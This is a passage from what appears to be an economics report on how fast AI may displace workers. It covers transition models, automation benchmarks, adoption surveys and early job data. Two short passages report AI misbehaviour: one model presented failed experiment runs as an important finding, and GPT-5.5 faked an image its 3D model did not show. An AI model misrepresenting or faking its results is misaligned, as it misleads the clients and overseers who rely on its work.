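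In the second wave, pay rose in the 1980s but employment did not follow until after 2000. Employers evidently wanted more workers and couldn't get them, since pay would have risen slowly too if the technology had merely spread slowly. The new workers who eventually arrived were mostly young, whereas in the early 1900s older men had moved into the factory trades almost as readily as younger ones.

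Adão and colleagues attribute much of the difference to skill specificity. They scored occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involves, and found that those that gained from information technology were much less like the rest of the economy than the factory trades had been. A farm labourer in 1900 could learn to run a machine more easily than a machinist in 1980 could become a scientist. The scores for 1900 are rough because the researchers had no comparable data for that period and had to use modern data instead.

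Their model describes how each generation divides its labour between the new work and the old:

*x* = *η* × *w* + *ψ* × *q*

Here *x* is the change in how much labour a generation supplies to the new work relative to the old, *w* is the change in relative pay today, and *q* is the change in relative pay over all the years ahead, as expected when that generation started work. *η* measures how easily people can move with the skills they have, and *ψ* measures how strongly newcomers' choice of training responds to future pay. People already working when the technology arrives chose their skills before it existed, so only the first term applies to them. If *η* is zero, they stay where they are however much the new work pays, and labour shifts only as young people replace them. In the model, about one worker in 36 retires each year, so newcomers make up 24 percent of the workforce after ten years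 and half of it after 25.

With nothing else changed, the model reproduces the information technology wave well when *η* is zero and the factory wave when *η* is extremely large. When *η* is zero, people who were working when the technology arrived could expect to miss half of the total adjustment. Raising *η* to 3 halves that share and cuts the welfare loss from a slow transition by about a third. The fit is good for such a small model, but it requires the two most extreme values of *η*, and Adão and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that skills explain the whole difference between the two waves.

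This model can't show how fast is too fast, because its technology arrives all at once and everybody always has a job. But it does suggest that the refill rate in the invented country depends on how well the new jobs suit the people who lost the old ones. A town that could replace 200,000 jobs a year with suitable work might replace far fewer if the new jobs were a poor match.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

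*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms automate too quickly because displaced workers have trouble borrowing against their future pay. This is true even by a standard that gives no weight to fairness. When a machine takes over a worker's job, the worker's pay falls and recovers some years later in another occupation. A worker who expected this recovery would want to borrow in the meantime, but few banks lend to a person without work based on a job that may exist in five years.

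A hypothetical displaced worker spends $600 a week now and expects to spend $900 in five years. Under the model's assumptions, an extra dollar in five years' time is worth only 55 cents today to this worker, who needs the money now. A firm deciding whether to automate uses the market interest rate, which is 2 percent a year, and counts the same dollar as 90 cents. The two valuations are:

worker: *e*^(−*ρt*) × *u*′(*cₜ*) / *u*′(*c*₀)  firm: *e*^(−*rt*)

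The worker discounts the future at rate *ρ*, the interest rate is *r*, and *u*′(*cₜ*) is how much an extra dollar matters to someone spending *cₜ* in year *t*. If the worker could borrow freely, the worker and the firm would value future money equally. A worker who has reached the borrowing limit values it less than the firm does.

Automation lowers displaced workers' pay most in the early years, before they have had a chance to move, and much of its benefit comes later. Firms have no reason to consider the timing of other people's pay, but these workers value early income so highly that slowing automation a little is worth more to them than it costs everyone else. The outcome is therefore inefficient in the economic sense, because a government could in principle make these workers better off without making anyone worse off.

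Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the United States from 1980, when routine occupations held 56 percent of jobs. In it, workers who change occupation lose 18 percent of their productivity and spend about four months out of work. Without intervention, firms take 16 years to get halfway to the final level of automation. At the best pace, they would take 22 years. To slow firms to that pace, the government taxes investment in automation at about 5 percent, raises the tax to about 7 percent over a decade, and then lowers it to roughly zero by year 25.

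The slower path is worth 0.80 percent of consumption to workers in the automated occupations, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The total gain is 0.20 percent. In the theory, no one loses, but this requires a second policy to stop displaced workers from crowding into other occupations and lowering pay there. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In their working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4 percent, twenty times as high. Both versions find a gain, and in further experiments with the published model it was larger when the pay gap between occupations opened faster than it did after 1980.

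The government could help workers whose jobs are automated just as much by topping up their wages, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that this would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about forty times what Trade Adjustment Assistance would cost if Congress funded it permanently at its 2022 level. They also expect borrowing limits to matter less where AI automates well-paid jobs, because those workers can borrow more easily than cashiers or machine operators.

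### Taxing adoption without slowing invention

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers a year leave routine jobs that machines are taking over, and 1.8 percent leave jobs that compete with Chinese imports. At those rates, 24 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second would have left after ten years. The model adds another 2 percent a year as older workers retire and young ones start in other jobs.

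Lehr and Restrepo infer these rates from pay, not from counts of people who changed jobs. They use the same studies of routine workers and Social Security records that showed lasting losses. If displaced workers had moved quickly to equally good jobs, their pay would have recovered, so the model matches the losses only if the rate is low.

With people stuck for so long, a temporary tax on the new technology or on imports can help by holding up their wages while they move. The best tax at any moment is:

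tax = sum over groups of (*W* / *m*) × (*v* − 1) × *e*

For each group of workers, *W* is its total wages, *m* is total spending on the technology, and *v* is how much more an extra dollar matters to the group than to the average person. The variable *e* is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1 percent. Suppose the disrupted workers earn $200 billion, firms spend $100 billion on the technology, an extra dollar matters 20 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and *e* is 0.2. Their part of the tax is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percent. Once half of them have left and spending has doubled, it falls to 2 percent. In the end all of them have left, so the tax falls to zero.

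Lehr and Restrepo arrive at early taxes of roughly 5 to 10 percent on both automation and Chinese imports. In the least gradual version, the tax falls to 1 percent by 2005 for imports and by 2020 for automation. Automating routine work lowers disrupted workers' consumption by 1 to 3 percent without a tax but raises it by up to 1 percent with one. The tax helps less with Chinese imports, which lower disrupted workers' consumption by around 10 percent without it and still by close to 9 percent with it.

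Yet Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slower technological progress. If the machines had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower for routine work, and the equivalent figure for China is 0.05 percent. A tax can still raise welfare, even though it also slows the use of machines, because it brings in revenue that slower progress does not.

In the model, a worker competing with a machine can't earn more than the machine costs. If the machine costs $100 a day, a 10 percent tax raises both that cost and the worker's wage to $110. The wage would also be $110 if engineers had made less progress and the machine itself cost $110. But with 1,000 machines in use, the tax brings in $10,000 a day that the government can give back to the public, whereas slower progress uses up an extra $10,000 a day in steel, electricity and engineers' time. The tax also stops a few firms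 from buying machines they would otherwise have bought. If there are 50 fewer machines, and each would have saved an average of $5 a day, the country loses $250 a day.

So a government that wants to protect displaced workers does better to tax the technology's use than to slow its improvement. With the best tax in place, faster progress always raises welfare in the model, because the government can slow adoption when needed. Beraja and Zorzi also use a tax and return the revenue, so their case for a 22-year transition doesn't support slower research either.

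If workers can save, the best policy in Lehr and Restrepo's model is to use taxes to delay both automation and Chinese imports for four or five years, giving people time to build up savings and start to move. The delay sacrifices little because the technology is new in those years and would have saved firms little.

### Colombia's two-year reform

Colombia cut its average tariff on manufactured imports from about 40 percent in 1990 to about 13 percent by 1992. Counting other barriers and surcharges, the effective rate was 75 percent in 1990 and, for most industries, 25 percent by 1992. Lehr and Restrepo use their model to examine whether two years was too fast.

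They estimate that about 3 percent of workers could leave the protected jobs each year, a rate they also infer from pay, using Goldberg and Pavcnik's finding that a 10-point tariff cut lowered an industry's relative wages by 1 percent. At that rate, the best policy still begins with a large cut in protection, to between 6 and 14 percent above the final level. It then removes the rest over decades, with about a quarter of the original extra protection left in 2000. Colombia's actual pace would have been right only if about 20 percent of these workers could have left each year.

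The reform raised most workers' consumption by 2.4 percent and lowered that of the disrupted 3.4 percent by 10 to 12 percent. A slower reform would have reduced those losses by 1 to 2 points and everyone else's gain by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Averaged over the whole workforce, the benefit to disrupted workers is 0.03 to 0.07 points, less than the others give up. The slower reform is therefore better only if a benefit to the people who lost most counts for considerably more than the same benefit to others. Many people would accept that, but it is a judgement about fairness that can't be settled with the model.

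The government also had a political reason to move quickly. It had first planned a gradual reform, but then feared that firms wouldn't believe in it and that opponents would stop it halfway. The model assumes that a government can announce a thirty-year schedule and keep to it, which few have done.

### A queue for new jobs

In the first three models, one displaced worker's move doesn't make it harder for another to retrain. Lehr and Restrepo mention that retraining might become harder when many people do it at once, and call this an important reason for gradualism, but leave it out of their calculations. Levy Yeyati's model centres on this problem. It gives the economy a limited adjustment capacity, meaning the number of displaced workers it can retrain and place in new jobs per year.

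The model starts with how technologies usually spread: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few users remain to convert. If *a* is the share of eventual adoption that has already happened, it grows by

d*a*/d*t* = *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

where *κ* sets the speed. Levy Yeyati assumes that machines eventually take over 35 percent of labour tasks. The share of the workforce displaced each year is then 0.35 × *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*). The product *a* × (1 − *a*) is largest when adoption is half complete, when it equals one quarter, so displacement peaks at 0.35 × *κ* / 4. Going from 10 to 90 percent of adoption takes 4.39 / *κ* years. These two formulas give the first two rows of the table.

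| | Slower path (*κ* = 0.3) | Faster path (*κ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 percent of adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6 percent | 8.75 percent |
| Total displacement after the first 10 percent | 31.5 percent | 31.5 percent |
| Share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0 percent | 26.0 percent |
| The same people as a share of the workforce | 2.5 percent | 8.2 percent |

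In a country with 150 million jobs, peak displacement would be 3.9 million people a year on the slower path and 13.1 million on the faster one, compared with the recent American figure of about 2.5 million.

The number of people who complete the move to new work each year is

*M* = *Z* × (1 − *e*^(−1.26 × *U* / *Z*))

where *U* is the number waiting or in training and *Z* is capacity. The figure 1.26 comes from federal training records and implies that a worker in an uncrowded system needs about nine and a half months. In the main scenario *Z* is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. If 2 percent of the workforce is in the queue, the formula implies an average wait of about 15 months. If 10 percent is in the queue, the wait is nearly four years, because the system is already working almost at its limit.

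While they wait, people sometimes get the chance to leave the labour force for good, perhaps through disability insurance or early retirement. They take it if it looks better than staying in the queue. Staying looks worse when the queue is long, or when workers expect pay in their new occupation to fall because millions of others are entering it too. A fast transition therefore permanently shrinks the labour force, which can't happen in the invented country.

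Each person who joins the queue also slows everyone else in it. Displacing one worker at the peak of the slower path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings, of which the worker loses about 1.22 and others in the queue lose 1.29. An employer that had to compensate the workers it displaced would still ignore about half of the loss. Waiting five years would lower the cost to others to 0.46 years of earnings, but no single employer has a reason to wait.

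Faster adoption also has a benefit, since the productivity gain arrives sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the gain must be for the faster path to break even:

break-even gain = (extra loss from exits + extra loss from waiting) / value of adopting earlier

To break even in market output, the technology must eventually raise productivity by 12.0 percent, of which 8.1 points offset the exits and 3.8 offset the time in the queue. But people who stop working also gain free time, which field experiments suggest is worth about 58 percent of their lost pay. Counting that value lowers the break-even gain to 7.2 percent.

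The weakest part of the model is the capacity figure, because nobody has measured it. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to peak displacement on the slower path, so that path fits by construction. Levy Yeyati also adjusts the model so that the exit rate on the slower path matches the 8 percent found in a January 2024 survey of displaced workers. Of these figures, only the 26 percent is a result of the model, and it depends heavily on the assumed capacity. With half the capacity, exits rise from 24 to 45 percent. The only hard number available is the 37,119 displaced workers whom a federal programme trained in a recent year. That number is a poor guide to total capacity, since most people find new work without any programme.

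The conclusions have also become more cautious. In an April 2026 version, Levy Yeyati found that the best speed of adoption was slower than the market's. The November version compares particular speeds but doesn't identify the best one.

### What the models assume about new jobs

| Model | What holds workers back | What they find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Adão and colleagues | Skills that don't transfer | Jobs for everyone, at pay that adjusts |
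| Beraja and Zorzi | Few chances to move, months without work, no credit | Work that uses less of their skill, in occupations where pay is rising |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Only 1.8 to 3 percent can leave each year | Full pay in jobs where wages are rising |
| Levy Yeyati | A queue for retraining | Jobs where pay falls as more people arrive |

The models differ most on pay in the jobs that machines don't take. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, automating routine work raises that pay by 11 percent, because other workers become more valuable when routine tasks cost less. Levy Yeyati treats the two parts of the economy as separate. Under that model's wage equation, pay in the absorbing jobs ends up about 22 percent lower on the slower path and 18 percent lower on the faster one, where fewer people ever reach them. Both figures exclude the general productivity gain, which the model adds at the end.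 This pessimistic assumption does not account for the result, since the break-even gain in welfare rises only slightly, to between 7.7 and 8.0 percent, when Levy Yeyati lets these jobs absorb people much more easily.

All four models assume that a job exists for anyone who manages to move. None of them includes towns, shops that close when a factory's workers stop spending, or recessions. Much of the China shock's lasting damage came through its effects on local economies, so the models probably understate the harm from rapid displacement in this respect. They may overstate it in others. Training capacity is fixed in Levy Yeyati's main results, although governments and firms would surely add places if millions of people were waiting. Letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year lowers the break-even gain only to 6.5 percent, but capacity might grow faster in a serious emergency.

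### The case for speed

Slowing adoption postpones the gains for everyone else. On the faster of Levy Yeyati's two paths, the productivity gain arrives about six years earlier on average. If the eventual gain is 10 percent, the faster path is worth roughly 60 percent of a year's output before discounting. The beneficiaries are hard to notice because each gains only a little, as when the China shock made toasters cheaper.

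Whether that is enough depends on how productive the technology is. Levy Yeyati compares the break-even figures with two estimates of the ten-year gain from AI, about 4.1 and 9.4 percent, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only the higher estimate justifies the faster path, and only in welfare terms, not in market output.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the assumption that machines take over 35 percent of labour tasks. Labour accounts for 60 percent of costs in the model, so the tasks still to be automated make up about 19 percent of all costs. Machines would have to do them roughly 38 percent more cheaply than people to raise output by 7.2 percent, and roughly 63 percent more cheaply to raise it by 12.0 percent. Lehr and Restrepo assume savings of 30 percent for routine work, based on industrial robots, which would fall short of both thresholds. Software that does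 a day's office work for a few dollars would easily exceed them. Rapid adoption is therefore worst when a technology is only just cheap enough to replace workers and hardly better than they were.

Policies other than slowing adoption can also reduce the harm. Doubling capacity in Levy Yeyati's model lowers the break-even gain in welfare from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, so even the lower OECD estimate would then justify the faster path. It also cuts the cost that a displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. Beraja and Zorzi agree with Lehr and Restrepo that governments would have no reason to tax automation if they could get enough money to the right workers. Their case for slowing adoption rests on governments being bad at this, and the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports that premise.

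But a tax on automation requires officials to identify the technologies that replace people. Nevada could tax driverless vehicles because they obviously replace drivers. Beraja and Zorzi concede that identifying such technologies would be harder with AI, since the same program may replace one worker and make another more productive.

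## How fast AI is entering work, 2022 to 2026

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has improved much faster than firms have changed how they work. Claims about how fast AI is entering work often mix up four rates: how quickly AI gets better at tasks, how quickly people start using it, how quickly firms reorganize around it, and how quickly jobs end. Only the last measures displacement, which can come long after a machine can do the work, as it did for many telephone operators.

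### What AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI can do on its own, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as animations, building designs and data analyses. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

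In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or six of 240. Many of the failures were obvious, such as corrupt files or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, equivalent to 99 of the 240, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Some of the early gains came from better testing conditions. The best score was 15.8 percent by mid-2026, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that agents by then had up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that sent flawed work back for revision. Firms can use the same methods, so the higher scores still matter to employers. Better conditions are less likely to explain the latest jump, from 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 to 41.3 percent for its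 successor.

A modest improvement in AI's skill can produce a jump like that. A client either accepts a floor plan or doesn't, so if many projects are just below the acceptable standard, a small gain can push many of them over it at once. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found mostly broad, continuous improvement.

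The research group Epoch AI got a less impressive result when it tested AI on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for employees. One model ran an experiment with limits so tight that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2's average had reached 82 percent.

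These results are compatible with the Remote Labor Index because a freelance brief contains nearly everything needed to do the job, while Epoch's tasks also require context and judgement. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and staff now partly automate that work. Removing tasks that AI can already do tends to lower its score, so the score of zero understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

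Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could replace whole occupations. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are unusually self-contained. For most occupations, there is hardly any evidence either way. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have even one task that current AI tests cover reasonably well.

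### How many people and firms use it

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from 13 to 78 percent, depending on what each survey counts. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers every quarter whether they use generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their job. FRED publishes the results as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, covers firms. TechInformed describes a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

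| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 | 45 percent |
| Workers who use any AI at work (Gallup) | February 2026 | 50 percent |
| Workers who use it at least a few times a week (Gallup) | February 2026 | 28 percent |
| Workers who use it every day (Gallup) | February 2026 | 13 percent |
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18 percent |
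| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 percent |
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI (Atlanta Fed) | Around the end of 2025 | 78 percent |

The 18 percent figure is low partly because it counts a bakery with three employees as much as a national supermarket chain. Weighting firms by size raises it to 32 percent, which is still lower than the share of workers who use AI. So some people must be using AI at firms that report not using it, perhaps because whoever answers the survey doesn't know. Other firms may overstate their use, because executives count small trials as adoption or want their firm to look modern.

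Growth in firms' use of AI is hard to measure because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve staff note, 2026). About 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 on the old question. On the new one, the share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Some of this apparent doubling comes from the new wording. Around the start of 2026, firms' plans had implied a rise to 22 percent within six months.

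Workers' use of generative AI has grown more steadily, from 35 percent in spring 2025 to 45 percent a year later. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that by late 2024 workers had adopted it about as quickly as personal computers, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Adoption now looks faster than it was for computers. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work, according to a federal survey. Generative AI reached 45 percent about three and a half years after ChatGPT launched.

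That comparison overstates AI adoption, because an employer in 1984 had to spend thousands of dollars on a computer and would probably expect someone to use it regularly, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which asked workers which of their tasks they use AI for, found that its use is spread thinly within occupations. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations, according to a summary by the St. Louis Fed. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

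If every worker eventually uses AI and adoption follows the curve in Levy Yeyati's model, the survey's growth since summer 2024 implies that it would take roughly 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of workers using AI. The past year's growth alone implies about 10 years. Levy Yeyati's slower path also takes about 15 years, but it describes machines taking over work, which may happen later than people starting to use them.

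### More code, but not much more software

Software is the best place to study the effects of intensive AI use, since programmers took it up early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that suggest the next few words of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

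Much less of this reached users. Projects rose by 50 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but people didn't use apps more in total. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. The finished product may still not arrive much sooner, because someone has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what doesn't work.

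Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A rough calculation with a standard formula shows the consequences:

output = (0.57 × *c*⁻³ + 0.43 × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of coding and *h* is what people get done in all the other steps, both equal to 1 before AI. The exponents follow from the elasticity, and with these weights a 180 percent rise in coding raises output by 30 percent, which matches the rise in releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only about 32 percent. But if a firm with the 180 percent rise also reorganized so that people got twice as much done in the other steps, output would rise by about 130 percent. Most of the potential gain is therefore in reorganization, which firms have barely started.

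### Electric motors

Factories had a similar experience with electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) describes how American factories in the 1890s drove their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper, single-storey buildings. But few owners would tear down a working factory to do this. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations.

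AI will probably take less time, since newer technologies have generally spread faster. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was shorter for more recent inventions. However, a country can adopt a technology long before most of its firms reorganize around it, so a shorter delay doesn't show that the kind of change David described has also sped up.

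### Why AI could displace workers faster

An office can start using AI without replacing its building or, usually, its computers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that customers could use over the internet immediately, at a price 20 percent below the previous version's. A factory owner who bought a motor in 1900 still had it in 1905, but an office that subscribes to an AI service can switch to a better model within days. A firm that reorganizes its work once may therefore be able to automate more of it every few months without another big investment.

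AI is also entering many occupations at once. In the 1920s, a telephone operator who lost her job could look for work as a typist, because the dial telephone didn't affect typing jobs. Today, AI can partly take over the work of typists, translators and programmers, so an office worker who loses one such job may find the alternatives shrinking too. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the problem could extend to jobs that don't exist yet. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people moved into. An AI with skills general enough for all current remote work could probably learn many new jobs as well, so places would replace lost jobs more slowly. AI does not yet have such general skills, as it can complete only 41 percent of a limited set of projects.

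### What could slow it down

The best models are expensive because they need a lot of computing capacity. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. Only 15.8 percent of attempts passed, so if every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional's price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, the cost would be about $360. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, so these estimates are high, but they show why an employer might not automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Cheaper models may soon be good enough for those tasks.

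Finding AI's errors also takes time. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking AI's version takes two. If the check fails, the person does the task from scratch. When AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, the average task takes 11.75 hours, which is longer than it would take without AI. At 41.3 percent, it takes 7.9 hours. The break-even success rate is 20 percent, the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. This may be one reason why years of rapid progress had little effect on many kinds of work, and it suggests that adoption could speed up suddenly once AI passes that point.

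AI can't yet do all of the checking itself. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't show. Some errors also cause trouble later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents raised warnings from automatic code checks by about 18 percent and code complexity by about 35 percent, and that these problems persisted even where the gain in speed faded.

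Firms also remain liable for what their AI does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but the same principle would make a hospital or an engineering firm cautious about removing the person who signs off on the work. There is little direct evidence of how much liability has slowed adoption.

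Customers are the last constraint, and they could make displacement either slower or faster. Some people will pay for a human tutor or lawyer even when AI is as good, which protects those jobs. But customers will buy only so much more. Total app use didn't rise when developers released more apps, much as the buyers in Ricardo's example didn't want four times as many stockings. A firm that can produce more than it can sell may grow more slowly than its technology allows, or make the same amount with fewer people.

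## What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to stand out in national figures. In November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, American unemployment was 4.0 percent, its lowest since January 2025, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). But fewer young people are working in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a loss of that kind could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

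### Danish workers with chatbots

In one of the first large studies, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and the economists linked their answers to official employment records. Most employers encouraged chatbots but some didn't, so the economists could compare similar workers under each approach. A rise in interest rates would affect both groups, so it shouldn't create a difference between them.

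One study of AI's effects on workers found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Its 2026 update found that AI had quickly changed how people did their jobs but still hadn't affected their pay after two years, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by the research institute RFBerlin. The results on pay and hours describe people already in the jobs studied, so they don't show whether those jobs had become harder to get.

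### Young workers in exposed occupations

That question became prominent in August 2025, when three Stanford economists published a study of payroll records. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then divided them into five groups from least to most exposed.

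Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 1,000 young people employed in those two groups at the start, there were about 890 at the end. There would have been about 1,100 if employment there had grown as it did in the other groups, so the shortfall was about 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations, and total employment in the most exposed group rose by 4 percent.

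Very little of this is displacement. Young people in jobs exposed to AI have not become more likely to leave or lose them, but firms have hired fewer young people into those jobs. Many factories in Germany and in the American towns exposed to Chinese imports also shrank by hiring fewer people.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work with it. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. For workers over 50, the difference was less than 1 point. Base pay hardly changed, but the pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

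Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two studies that also found fewer people entering junior jobs. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. That comparison has a weakness, because firms already cutting costs may be more likely to adopt AI. Tucker used government employment records. A third study, by Hyman, von Wachter and others, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which would be displacement in the strict sense.

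### Interest rates, the pandemic and outsourcing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and remote work made it easier to send office jobs abroad. Any of these could have reduced hiring of young office workers even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusting for other differences between them. The table covers ages 22 to 25.

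| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 9 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 10 |
| All three | −8.0 | 11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference because the jobs they hurt most, such as those in construction, are mostly jobs AI can't do. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. This is fairly good evidence, but the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

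The end of the pandemic boom accounts for part of the decline. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom's gains by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms makes the estimate slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it.

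Outsourcing can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears among jobs that people have to do in person. Exposed in-person jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, did worse than less exposed ones. However, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data and still found a link, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from the difference in data.

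Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the true difference could be zero. None of the least exposed occupations has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare. The adjustment may remove a real effect of AI, which is good at the sort of knowledge people learn at college. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may also have learned less, and employers may have noticed. A general slowdown in hiring would also do the most harm to people looking for their first job, although the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

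The size of the national effect is less certain still. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points, and the true gap could be zero. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than the rest. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains some of the difference. But young people may also have found office work in hospitals, schools and smaller firms that the payroll sample covers poorly. If so, the 19 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how many young people lack work.

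### The mix of occupations

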